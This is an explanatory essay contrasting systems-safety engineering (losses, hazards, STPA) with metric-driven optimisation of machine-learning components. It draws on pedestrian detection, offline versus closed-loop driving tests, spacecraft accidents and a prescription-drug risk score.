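# Systems-level safety analysis and metric-driven optimisation of machine-learning components in safety-critical systems

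## Two ways of making a machine-learning system safer

A safety-critical system, such as an aircraft, a car or a piece of hospital equipment, is one whose misbehaviour can kill, injure or cause other serious harm. Engineers increasingly build machine-learning models into such systems. These models are programs that get their behaviour from examples instead of from rules a person wrote. There are two broad ways of trying to make the resulting systems safer. Metric-driven optimisation, the ordinary practice of machine-learning developers, means choosing the data, design and settings that raise the model's scores on test data. In systems safety, engineers start from the harm they want to prevent and work out how the model, other equipment, people and the organisation could together cause it.

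Take a car with an automatic emergency brake. A camera films the road, a model marks any pedestrians in each frame, and a separate controller decides whether to brake. Suppose that in testing the model misses one pedestrian in ten.

A machine-learning team would look at the misses and might find that most involve people at dusk or people half hidden behind parked vans. The team would then collect and label more such pictures, retrain the model and check whether the miss rate had dropped.

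A safety engineer would first ask what the car does when the model misses a person. A miss in one frame may not matter if the model detects the same person a fraction of a second later. Even a correct detection may be useless if it arrives when the car is too close to stop, or if the controller discards it because the detections flicker on and off. Braking hard for a shadow can also cause a crash with the car behind. The engineer might well ask for a better model, but might instead leave the model unchanged and ask for a radar or a lower speed limit for the system.

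### The metric-driven loop

The developers start by collecting pictures and labelling each with the right answer ("pedestrian" or "no pedestrian"). They train the model on most of these pictures, adjusting the numbers inside it, often millions, until its errors on those pictures are small. They keep the rest out of training. A model can do well on pictures it was trained on, so only the held-out pictures give a fair idea of how it will do on new ones. The developers then score the model on the held-out pictures, examine its errors, change the data or the design, and repeat the process.

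This loop has a good record. The idea of programs that learn from data goes back to the late 1940s, and Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1957. But the US National Academies' committee study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the turning point for computer vision in 2012. That year, a neural network called AlexNet convinced people by far outscoring earlier methods on a shared test, naming the objects in ImageNet, a large public set of labelled pictures.

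The usual scores are all calculated from one table of counts. The counts below are invented and describe a test on 10,000 pictures, 200 of which contain a pedestrian.

| | Model reports a pedestrian | Model reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 180 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) |
| No pedestrian present | 60 (false positives) | 9,740 (true negatives) |

- Accuracy is the share of all pictures that the model gets right: (180 + 9,740) / 10,000 = 99.2%.
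- Precision is the share of the model's reports that are correct: 180 / (180 + 60) = 75%.
- Recall is the share of the pedestrians present that the model finds: 180 / (180 + 20) = 90%.
- The false-negative rate is the share it misses, or one minus recall: 20 / 200 = 10%.
- F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean: 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) = 0.82.

Each of these is a component metric, a score computed from a model's outputs on a dataset. Developers know that some of them make a model look better than it is. Pedestrians are rare in the test set here, so a model that never reported one would score 98% for accuracy. This is why people who build detectors pay more attention to recall and precision.

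Raising either precision or recall usually lowers the other. The model assigns a confidence to each possible pedestrian, and the developers choose the threshold above which it reports one. Suppose a lower threshold finds ten more of the pedestrians and adds 190 false alarms. Recall rises to 95%, precision falls to 43%, and F1 drops to 0.59. A developer who ranks models by F1 would keep the old threshold. Whether the car is safer with the new one depends on how hard it brakes for a false alarm and how closely other traffic follows, which the table doesn't show.

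### Losses, hazards and risk

Systems safety is about as old as the perceptron. In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, Leveson, an MIT professor of aeronautics whose work most of this literature builds on, traces it to the aerospace engineers who worked on American intercontinental missiles in the 1950s. Civil nuclear power was another influence. According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), rigorous approaches to safety mostly arose after the Second World War, when the Atomic Energy Commission had to argue about safety in public.

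Safety engineers begin with losses. A loss is an outcome that those responsible for the system will not accept. A death is the obvious one, though NASA also counts destroyed property, a failed mission and damage to the environment. (Machine-learning developers use "loss" for the error that training reduces, which is an unrelated sense.)

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss when the surroundings are unfavourable. For the car, one hazard is that it is approaching a person and is too close to stop in time. Even if the person jumps clear, the car should never have been in that state. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) takes this definition from Leveson and explains why it is useful to designers. They can control the car's speed and how far ahead it detects things, but not whether people walk into the road, so a hazard stated in terms of speed and detection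 distance turns readily into a requirement. Leveson's method for getting from losses to requirements is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which looks for inadequate control within the system.

Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. The National Academies committee, adapting its terms from an international standards guide, defines tolerable risk as the level society will accept in a given setting, and counts a system as safe when its risk falls below that level. Safety in this sense is a matter of degree, and people tolerate more risk from a military aircraft than from an airliner. The tradition has also produced results. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day would, on average, have one fatal accident in about 25,000 years.

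Leveson holds that there may be better ways to understand and communicate risk than calculating probabilities, and she prefers to state constraints that the system must never violate. *System safety engineering* (2014), a commentary on her book, gives her example from the chemical plant at Bhopal, where the constraint was that the toxic intermediate, methyl isocyanate, must never come into contact with water. The commentary also describes her impatience with "fly-fix-fly", the habit of improving safety only after an accident. The metric-driven loop is somewhat similar, since it repairs errors that have already appeared. The comparison is fair when errors first appear on the road, but a little unfair when they appear on held-out images, where they do no harm.

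### Reliable parts, unsafe systems

A component is reliable when it keeps doing what its specification says, which is different from being safe. *Safety Engineering*, a set of course notes from Fort Hays State University, distinguishes conforming to a specification from not causing damage. Leveson's central claim is that safety is a property of the whole system. It depends on how the parts interact, so a system can be unsafe even when every part works as specified.

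Leveson's best-known illustration is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost on 3 December 1999. Her paper *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* reconstructs what probably happened. Each of the three landing legs had a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. The software had to cut the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of that signal, or the lander might tip over. Such sensors also give a brief false signal when the legs unfold. Engineers knew this, but nobody described it in the software requirements, and the programmers did not allow for it. The software apparently registered the false signal as a landing. When it began to use the sensor data at a height of 40 metres, it shut down the engines, and the lander hit the surface at 22 metres per second.

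The spacecraft sent no data during its descent, so this cause is an inference, but investigators thought it by far the most likely one. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) also explains why testing did not catch the problem. Because of a design error, the sensors were wired incorrectly during the test of the whole lander, so the false signals never appeared, and nobody repeated the test with the wiring corrected.

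The example is slightly less clear-cut than it is sometimes presented, because the software did have a general requirement to guard against a premature touchdown signal. It arguably broke that requirement, which sat one level above the detailed ones the programmers worked from. NASA blamed inadequate software design as well as inadequate testing. But the sensors behaved as sensors of their kind do, and making them or the computer more reliable would not have saved the lander. The detailed requirements did not include a statement of how the sensors and software fitted together.

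Leveson describes the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996. The rocket carried two guidance computers so that the backup could take over if the primary failed. Both received the same unexpected input value and shut down, as they were designed to do. The designers had assumed that faults would be random hardware breakdowns, which a spare is a sensible way to guard against, but a spare does not protect against a design flaw that both computers share.

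An unreliable system can also be safe. A shuttle bus that halts whenever its sensors disagree would be unreliable, but it might hurt nobody. Leveson therefore holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

### Average cases and restricted domains

The National Academies committee considers the gap between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers its most important finding. The two communities differ in methods, standards and culture, and they rarely talk to each other. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports on a webinar at which committee member Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, said that machine-learning researchers have generally cared about average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, particularly where the danger is high. The pedestrian detector, for example, could have 90%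 recall over all pictures but very poor recall for people crossing at night.

George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, described opposite design philosophies. Safety engineers restrict the domain to reach a given level of safety, while machine-learning researchers try to build a model that generalises to every environment. Safety engineers therefore want to write down the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as dry motorways in daylight. Machine-learning projects often leave it implicit, so the domain is whatever the training and test data happen to cover, and those data may have come from somewhere else. An ordinary component has a written specification, but for a learned component, as the committee observes, the set of training examples is the specification. This makes it hard to say what "working as specified" would mean for a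 pedestrian detector.

The committee also gives 97.0% as the accuracy of the best vision model on ImageNet, and one error in a billion as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. These figures are not directly comparable, because the ImageNet result, from a 2019 paper, is based on wrong labels per picture, whereas aviation engineers usually state their one in a billion per hour of flight. The gap is still enormous however it is measured, and the committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot close it alone. Engineers would have to design systems that reach the required failure rate even though the model inside does not.

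### How the dispute reached machine learning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) is a widely cited list of research problems. It defines an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results, and it classifies accidents by where in the technical design process things went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), which dates from a 2020 workshop, objects that real accidents do not fit this classification and compares three of the listed problems with actual cases.

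Two of the cases are car crashes. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as she crossed the road outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review their drivers' behaviour but rarely did, and Raji and Dobbe stress that American accident investigators faulted the company's safety culture. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot ran into a truck crossing its path in Florida. The automatic emergency brake did not activate, and the investigators found that the car's driver monitoring did not keep the driver engaged. Raji and Dobbe argue that, since both products were in effect being tested in public, everyone should have expected them to fail at some point, and that the safety measures around them deserved the scrutiny.

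An account of these cases that covers only the model leaves out factors that the investigators thought mattered. Model performance may still be important, since in both crashes a model that recognised the obstacle in time might have saved a life. A few selected cases also cannot show how common this pattern is.

Two years later, Dobbe developed the complaint into a programme of seven lessons from Leveson, applied to AI. He objects that an objective function, the single quantity that training pushes up or down, combines many different dangerous situations without anyone having to specify them. Investigators of the Florida crash found that Tesla's system was never designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path. Dobbe sees two possible fixes, which are to make such predictable scenes detectable or to allow the vision system to operate only where its errors cannot create a hazard. A machine-learning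 team would choose to improve detection, whereas restricting where the system operates is a safety engineer's approach and doesn't change any component metric.

Dobbe made this argument again in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report. The title of *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) is a criticism of another component metric, AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

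Most safety engineers use component metrics too. As the National Academies committee describes, they commonly set a tolerable risk for the whole system and then divide it into targets for subsystems and components. Meeting a target may require only a better sensor. The committee also wants better models, with verified accuracy throughout the operating domain, and anyone building the pedestrian brake needs to know the false-negative rate. The dispute is over how much can be concluded from such a number alone. The committee considers general performance metrics usually insufficient for evaluating safety without other evidence. Engineers in many industries present that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Dobbe goes further, arguing that developers should assume the model will fail and show that they know what to do when it does.

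## What a test score can and cannot say about risk

How many people a car hits depends on more than its pedestrian detector's false-negative rate. Test error and expected harm are both sums over the situations a system meets. Comparing them term by term shows what a component metric leaves out and when that matters.

### Test error and expected harm

For the first sum, divide what the car may meet into situations, such as a pedestrian by day and a pedestrian at night. Multiply each situation's share of the test data by the model's chance of error in it, and add up the results:

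test error = sum of (share of test data × chance of error)

Expected harm is the average amount of harm over a long period of use. Its sum takes the shares from use instead of from the test data, and it has two more factors:

expected harm = sum of (share of use × chance of error × chance that the error causes harm × severity of the harm)

Misses and false alarms need separate terms because a miss endangers the pedestrian and a false alarm endangers the car behind. The sum covers only harm caused by the model's errors, so a correct detection that comes too late to stop the car would need its own term.

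A hypothetical example shows how much the two sums can differ. Two detectors, A and B, are tested on the same 1,000 pedestrians, 900 by day and 100 at night. Suppose the probability that a miss causes a collision is 0.001 by day and 0.05 at night, and that all collisions are equally severe.

| | Missed by day (of 900) | Missed at night (of 100) | Recall | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
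| Detector A | 18 | 12 | 97.0% | 18 × 0.001 + 12 × 0.05 = 0.618 |
| Detector B | 36 | 4 | 96.0% | 36 × 0.001 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.236 |

Detector A has better recall than detector B but more than two and a half times as many expected collisions. B's advantage in safety doesn't depend much on the exact chance that a miss causes a collision. B has 18 more misses by day and A has 8 more at night, so B is safer whenever a miss at night is more than 18/8, or 2.25, times as likely to cause a collision as a miss by day.

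Multiplying averages to get from recall to risk works only when the chance of a miss is uncorrelated with the harm it would do. If misses fell evenly over all 1,000 encounters, the average chance that a miss caused a collision would be 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059. Multiplying that by B's 40 misses gives 0.236, which is correct because B misses 4% of pedestrians both by day and at night. Multiplying it by A's 30 misses gives 0.177, less than a third of the true figure, because A misses 2% by day and 12% at night, when a miss does the most damage. Expected harm per encounter equals the average chance of an error times the average harm an error would do, plus their covariance, which overall recall does not measure.

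### Where scores and risk diverge

In the example, the mismatch between score and risk comes entirely from the unequal consequences of errors, since the same pedestrians appeared in the test and on the road. To account for this, developers can weight errors by consequence when they compute a score, but they then have to estimate the weights.

Exposure may also differ between the test and the road. With the miss rates above, A has the better recall as long as fewer than 20% of encounters happen at night. Given the collision chances above, however, it is safer only if fewer than about 0.5% do. Between those two figures, A has the better recall but is more dangerous. A company that kept its cars off the road after dark would be right to choose A, so the choice of operating domain can reverse the safety ranking of two models even when neither has changed.

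Exposure can also shift while a system is in use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), a University of York guide to building safety cases for learned components, gives the example of models that predict which COVID-19 patients in intensive care will die. These models are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which vary with demand and capacity. When a hospital becomes crowded and admits only its sickest patients to intensive care, the model is used on a different population from that of a month earlier.

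Errors may cluster in time, so detectors with the same recall can carry different risks. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second and the car can brake safely if the detector finds the pedestrian in at least one of them. If a detector has 90% recall per frame and its misses are independent, it will miss all ten frames about once in ten billion seconds. Another detector might find nine people in ten in every frame and never find the tenth, perhaps because of a dark coat. Its recall per frame is also 90%, but it fails for one person in ten. Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes. Engineers who work on detecting signs from aircraft face the same problem.

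Other equipment and people affect what an error leads to. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a second, conventional component doing the same job may reduce what the learned one has to achieve. In cancer screening, much depends on how closely an independent clinician checks the model's output. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on an automatic system. Imagine that a detector misses 40 pedestrians and an attentive driver catches 90% of the misses, so that four go uncaught. Developers halve the misses to 20, the driver comes to trust the car and catches only 70%, and now six go uncaught. (These numbers are invented too, but the direction of the effect is a familiar worry.)

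Finally, the target a model is trained on may differ from the goal of the system, in which case a better test score helps little. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) mentions a prescription risk score that was meant to prevent overdoses but was optimised to reduce the diversion of drugs to illegal use. The industry white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) divides a model's error into three parts, which arise because the chosen type of model cannot represent the target function exactly, the training data are only a sample, and training may stop at an imperfect solution. All three are departures from the target function, so a model without them would still cause any harm that comes from the target itself.

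### When a better score does mean lower risk

A new model reduces expected harm if it has a lower chance of each kind of error in every situation and nothing else changes. This means that the situations occur as often as before, errors have the same consequences, and the people and equipment around the model use it in the same way. Every term in the expected-harm sum then falls, so we can conclude that harm falls without knowing the collision chances or severities. Because errors can cluster, the errors counted must be those that matter to the system, such as missing a person for a whole second.

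A proportional improvement has the same effect. If more training data halve the misses both by day and at night, expected collisions from misses halve too, as long as false alarms do not rise. Many improvements in machine learning are roughly this broad, because a larger network or dataset tends to help in most situations. Two successive versions of the same detector may well lack the opposite strengths invented for the detectors in the example, and then the version with higher recall would usually be safer.

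Another argument for metric-driven work is that misses are easier to measure than collisions. On average, detector A causes one collision in about 1,600 encounters and detector B one in about 4,200. A team that relied on collisions to compare the detectors would have to drive a long way and hurt people. Misses are far more common, and the team can count them in an afternoon from labelled images. The chances that a miss causes a collision are much harder to estimate, and a risk calculation based on bad guesses about them could be worse than the miss rate alone.

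Speed also matters because developers compare hundreds of versions. Rescoring a model on stored pictures is quick and repeatable, whereas a simulated drive, the usual alternative to real roads, may take up to half an hour on a desktop computer and can give a different result each time. A team can also split the score by situation with little extra work. With separate recall figures for day and night, the team would have seen A's weakness immediately. Finding and repairing such a weakness is an ordinary part of metric-driven work.

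These arguments need evidence that the conditions hold in practice. The best place to look is automated driving, where researchers have repeatedly scored models on recorded data and then let the same models drive.

### Offline scores and closed-loop driving

In an offline (open-loop) test, the model receives recorded images, which its outputs cannot change. In a closed-loop test, its outputs steer the car, usually in a simulator, and so affect the images it receives next. A small steering error then moves the car to one side, which gives the model a slightly unfamiliar view and may lead to a larger error.

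*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) describes an early test of whether offline scores predict driving performance. Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer in the CARLA simulator, varying the training data, network depth and several other settings. An automated expert controlled the accelerator and brake. The offline score was the mean squared difference between the network's steering angle and the expert's. The closed-loop score was the share of 25 trips that the network completed in a town and weather it had not trained on.

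The correlation between the two was only 0.39 in strength, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relation and 0 would mean none. The analysis excluded the half of the models with the worst offline scores, which may partly explain the weak correlation, because narrowing the range usually lowers a correlation. Two networks had similar offline errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The network that always crashed made a large but brief steering mistake in a turn, which hardly changes the average error over a long recording.

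The same experiment shows that developers can improve an offline test a good deal. When Codevilla and colleagues added pictures from two side cameras, the correlation rose to 0.77. The side cameras give views like those a car has after drifting off course, so the test measures whether the network can steer back. Changing the error formula also helped. With the forward camera alone, the correlation was 0.61 for absolute error, which gives less weight to large mistakes than squared error does. It was 0.64 for the share of moments at which the error was large relative to the correct angle. In 12 comparisons that imitated a developer choosing one setting, choosing by this last measure found the best driver 10 times, against 6 for squared error.

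Adding up errors over successive moments did not improve the offline score's correlation with closed-loop results, and neither did weighting the errors by speed. Adding them up was a sensible idea, because random jitter cancels out while a steady bias to one side eventually takes the car off the road. It is hard to devise a good offline score without closed-loop results to check it against.

In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) ran offline and closed-loop tests on two public steering networks in 50 simulated scenarios. The two tests gave different verdicts in 44% of the scenarios for one network and 34% for the other. In every disagreement, the network passed the offline test but strayed too far from its lane in the closed-loop test.

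The follow-up by Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, added a third network and used 90 scenarios. A network passed offline if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and passed in closed loop if the car stayed within about one metre of the lane centre. The team chose the steering limit to match the distance limit, since a car pointing 2.5 degrees off course at 30 km/h drifts about a metre in 2.7 seconds. The offline and closed-loop verdicts differed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of scenarios for the three networks. In one published case, the steering error was below one degree in every image, but the small errors accumulated and the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane.

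Pooling the three networks gives a clearer picture of what each offline verdict was worth.

| Offline verdict | Scenarios | Failed in closed loop | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 76 | 74 | 97% |
| Pass | 194 | 150 | 77% |
| All | 270 | 224 | 83% |

An offline failure reliably predicted failure in the closed-loop test, with two exceptions that were close to the limit. The chance of failure fell only from 83% to 77% when a model passed offline. Developers could therefore use the offline test to reject models early, but it could not replace the closed-loop test. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as a straight road or rain, under which a developer could trust the offline result and skip the simulation. No rule they found predicted agreement between the two tests more than 71% of the time.

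These networks were trained on sunny footage and the scenarios included snow and fog, so a failure rate of 83% is not surprising. The comparison between the two tests is fair because the offline test used simulated images of the same scenarios, but the results may not carry over to networks that drive well enough to be put in a car.

### Newer models and better offline scores

The strongest evidence in favour of offline scores comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models on about 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The models take five seconds of recorded movement and predict the next eleven, both for Waymo's car and for the road users around it. The researchers varied model size, the amount of data and the computing power used for training. Offline error fell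 as a power law with computing power, meaning that each doubling cut the reducible part of the error by the same proportion. Results in closed-loop simulation improved as offline error fell. The researchers take this as support for improving a driving model by working on its offline scores, though they acknowledge that the conventional view in their field is that offline and closed-loop evaluations are misaligned.

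These conditions are close to the favourable ones described above. The models share one design, and the surrounding system and the simulator stay the same, so more training improves performance broadly. A developer deciding whether to spend more on training such a model can probably rely on the offline error. However, the tests ran in simulation, and a trend within one family does not show that offline error can rank two different designs.

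Other evidence is less encouraging about that second use. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) connected leading models that predict how other road users will move to several motion planners, the programs that choose the car's own path. Higher offline accuracy did not always lead to better driving. Driving also depended on how consistent a model's predictions were from one moment to the next and how well they suited the planner. In some cases, a reduced model with up to 86% fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) drove as well as the full model or better. A team that selected its predictor by offline accuracy could therefore choose a larger model that drives no better than a smaller one.

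Designers of offline tests have tried to build safety into the score. The older measure for planners, displacement error, is the average distance between the planned path and the path a human driver took. A safe plan can score badly on this measure. If an obstacle could be passed safely on either side, a planner that picks the side the human driver didn't take is still penalised. The error can also be low for a planner that uses no information about the road. Earlier researchers found that a simple network given only the car's speed and acceleration matched the best published results on nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings.

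NAVSIM, a newer offline benchmark, instead checks each four-second plan for faults. Its score combines five marks:

score = no at-fault collision × stays on drivable road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

Because the first two marks multiply everything else, a plan that causes a collision can score zero however smooth it is. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the NAVSIM score predicts closed-loop driving better than displacement error does. They collected published results for eight driving systems tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short simulated routes. The rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the Bench2Drive driving score was 0.90. For displacement error, they report a correlation of −0.36 across seven systems (a good measure would be near −1, since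 lower error is better), but the figures in their table give −0.14. With so few systems, neither of these two values differs reliably from zero.

A correlation of 0.90 is impressive, and much higher than Codevilla and colleagues obtained from squared steering error, although the two studies calculated correlation differently. But it comes from eight systems with different sensors, networks and training data, and a single system's driving score can vary by about five points between runs. The components of the NAVSIM score are also less reassuring about safety, because avoiding at-fault collisions had a correlation of only 0.45 with the driving score, compared with 0.83 for progress along the route.

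The SafeDrive system is the clearest case. It scored highest of the eight systems for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe margin in time, but ranked only fifth in closed-loop testing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which leads to timeouts and penalties for slow driving. Their explanation is plausible but doubtful in detail, because they also report that the scoring protocol used for these eight results records slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit.

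The driving score also does not measure expected harm. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. Under the stricter of the benchmark's two protocols, two penalties for slow driving multiply a route's score by 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which lowers it slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does, at 0.50. A car can therefore gain points by driving more boldly. A high correlation with this score shows that NAVSIM predicts a mixture of competence and safety, but it does not show which of the eight systems would injure the fewest people.

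NAVSIM also has a limit that better marks cannot remove. It replays the recorded movements of other road users regardless of what the tested car does. If the car cuts in front of another, the other carries on as recorded, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve. A later version adds some views from near the human driver's path, but the benchmark's designers prepare these in advance. *LaWanle* (2026), a paper on why driving models fail at simple turns, points out that the model still never sees a view that its own plan produced.

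*LaWanle* also cites a test that focused on dangerous events, in which a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle forced the car to react. Two well-known driving models, UniAD and VAD, collided in 89% and 93% of the runs. Yet UniAD has the lowest displacement error of the seven systems Wang and colleagues list. Scenes this dangerous are rare in ordinary driving, so these rates are a poor guide to how often either model would crash on a normal trip. But they show that a good average over everyday recordings is weak evidence of how a model will handle emergencies, where most of the harm is likely to occur.

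### How errors grow in the loop

Work on other machines helps explain why closed-loop results can be so much worse. *Where to Look* (2026) tested models that move through a scene step by step until they reach a given viewpoint. One model chose the same action as an expert 72.1% of the time when it started each step from a position on the expert's route, but it reached the goal in 9.4% of attempts when it followed its own route. An attempt takes about 30 decisions, and the model had not been trained to recover from positions the expert would not have been in.

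If all 30 steps had to be right and errors were independent, the model would succeed in 0.721 to the power of 30, or about 0.005%, of attempts, which is even worse than its actual result. Many of its departures from the expert's choices must therefore have been harmless or reversible. The offline score makes the model look better than it is if errors lead to more errors, and worse than it is if most errors do not matter. The size of each effect depends on the task, so one cannot work out the closed-loop result from the offline score alone.

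*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) gives a simple model of the first effect for robots that work with people. The chance of an error at each step starts at ε₀ and rises by k with each error the robot makes. After (1 − ε₀)/k errors, the chance reaches 1 and every later step goes wrong. If the chance starts at 2% and rises by two percentage points per error, this takes 49 errors. An offline test returns the robot to the recorded state before each step, so it measures ε₀ but not k. The test also keeps the person's goals as recorded, although people adapt to what a robot does.

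An offline number sometimes predicts closed-loop performance well but in an unexpected direction. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) measured how much an error in a robot arm's position readings shifted its planned movement. Among 16 versions of one type of controller, the rank correlation between this shift and closed-loop success was 0.93. Versions that reacted less to a false reading tended to fail more often, and the version that reacted least failed most often. Most developers would presumably have preferred a small shift, because it looks like robustness. After fitting a curve to the results of other versions, the researchers could predict a new version's success rate without running it.

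Such a curve could also be fitted for driving models, but someone would have to run enough closed-loop tests to fit it, and repeat them when the design or the surroundings change. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats NAVSIM-type scores as proxy evidence and recommends supporting any claim about a planner with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other road users react.

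## Analysing hazards, from losses to requirements

A closed-loop driving test can count crashes and lane departures because everyone already agrees that these are bad. For many other systems, it is less clear what to count. Hazard analysis identifies how a system could cause harm and what would prevent it, ideally before anyone builds the system. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides STPA into four steps: agreeing on losses and hazards, drawing the control structure, looking for unsafe control actions and writing loss scenarios.

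Jatho and colleagues applied these steps to a risk score for prescription drugs. Every American state has a prescription drug monitoring programme, which is meant to curb addiction, misuse and overdose. A machine-learning model calculates a patient's score, and most programmes require doctors and pharmacists to check it when they prescribe or dispense certain drugs. The analysts were five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA specialist. They had no access to a real scoring system or its data, so they worked from user manuals, pharmacy procedures, state laws and published research.

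### Losses and hazards

In the first step, analysts list the losses and hazards and write a constraint for each hazard. To identify the losses, they ask what each group with a stake in the system values and turn each value into a loss. Patients, for example, value their lives and relief from pain, and doctors value being able to use their own judgement.

Jatho and colleagues merged about 30 losses into five kinds: death, injury or disability; unequal benefit or harm between social groups; social and economic injury; worse healthcare; and pressure on patients to turn to crime or unsafe treatment. They listed 11 hazards and linked each to the losses it could lead to. The hazards include over-prescribing, under-prescribing, a score that is too high or too low, and abandonment, where doctors stop treating a patient. A leaked score is the only hazard they linked to all five kinds of loss.

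According to the *STPA Handbook*, a hazard should describe the system as a whole and should not name a component or a cause. An analyst who lists "brake failure" as a hazard may never look for cases in which the brakes work and the aircraft still fails to stop. By this standard, some entries for the risk score, such as biased data and excessive false positives, are causes of hazards. The mistake is understandable because machine-learning researchers know these problems best, but it can narrow the search for remedies. An analyst who lists "excessive false positives" may consider only a better model, although there are many ways to prevent abandonment.

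The handbook also advises starting with about seven to ten hazards and adding detail later. The list can easily grow too long to manage. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used a language model to help analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They got 1,159 hazards from 145 losses and had to merge the hazards into 50.

To get a constraint, analysts turn a hazard round. "Aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation". They can add a second constraint for what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway, such as detecting the violation and keeping the aircraft from colliding. Neither constraint mentions a collision-avoidance system, because choosing a solution this early could rule out a better one. For the risk score, a constraint against abandonment might be that no patient may lose access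 to treatment because of a score alone. (This is an illustration, as Jatho and colleagues do not list constraints.)

### The control structure

In the second step, analysts use the constraints and what they know about the equipment, people and organisations involved to draw the control structure. Each controller sends control actions to the process below it and receives feedback from it. The controller also has a process model, which is its picture of the current state of things, and a way of deciding what to do based on that model. For a person, these are a mental model and a set of procedures or habits. Controllers with more authority go higher in the diagram. An arrow from one controller to another means only that the first can send a command, and analysts do not assume that the second will obey.

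Jatho and colleagues identified seven main control loops around the risk score and analysed two: one for patient care and one for decisions about the problem and the data during development. In the patient-care loop, the score is the control action. The other entries in this table are illustrations.

| Part of the loop | In the prescription case |
|---|---|
| Controller | The scoring system (added) |
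| Process model | An estimate of how likely the patient is to misuse the drug (added) |
| Control action | The risk score |
| Controlled process | The patient's treatment by doctors and pharmacists (added) |
| Feedback | Records of drugs prescribed and dispensed (added) |

Drawing a loop like this can reveal missing feedback before the analysis goes further. The handbook derives the feedback a controller needs from the controller's responsibilities. For example, an aircraft's brake controller that must pulse the brakes in a skid has to detect the skid, so it needs the wheel speeds. If the scoring system is supposed to prevent overdoses, someone has to report overdoses to the people who maintain it, and the loop in the table contains no such report.

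The score arguably belongs in the diagram as feedback, since it only advises the doctor, who makes the decision. The handbook says that classification mistakes of this kind usually have little effect on the results. An analyst who treats the score as feedback will still have to ask, in the fourth step, what happens if it is missing or wrong.

### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, analysts take each control action from the diagram and list in a table the ways it could create a hazard. They ask whether there is a hazard if the controller withholds the command, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The handbook describes these four types as provably complete, meaning that every unsafe command belongs to one of them, but analysts may still miss some unsafe commands.

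An entry should name the controller, the type, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. The handbook's example is an automatic brake that provides the brake command during a normal take-off. The context matters most, because a command that was unsafe in every context would not belong in the design.

The following table gives examples for the risk score. Jatho and colleagues supplied the entries without a mark, and the marked ones are illustrations.

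| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The system provides no score for a patient who is susceptible to addiction, and the score defaults to zero | Over-prescribing |
| Given | The system provides a score for a patient whose long-term treatment is working (context added) | Abandonment; less effective treatment; the patient gives up on the medical system |
| Given, wrong amount | The system provides a score that is too high | Under-prescribing; abandonment; excessive false positives; and others |
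| Mistimed | The score arrives after the patient has left with the drug (added) | Over-prescribing (added) |
| Applied too long | A high score stays in force after the reason for it has gone (added) | Abandonment (added) |

Jatho and colleagues replaced the question about duration with one about amount, which suits a score better. (The handbook treats a wrong amount as a case of the second type.) They also marked timing as not applicable, which is debatable because a score is only as current as the records it is based on.

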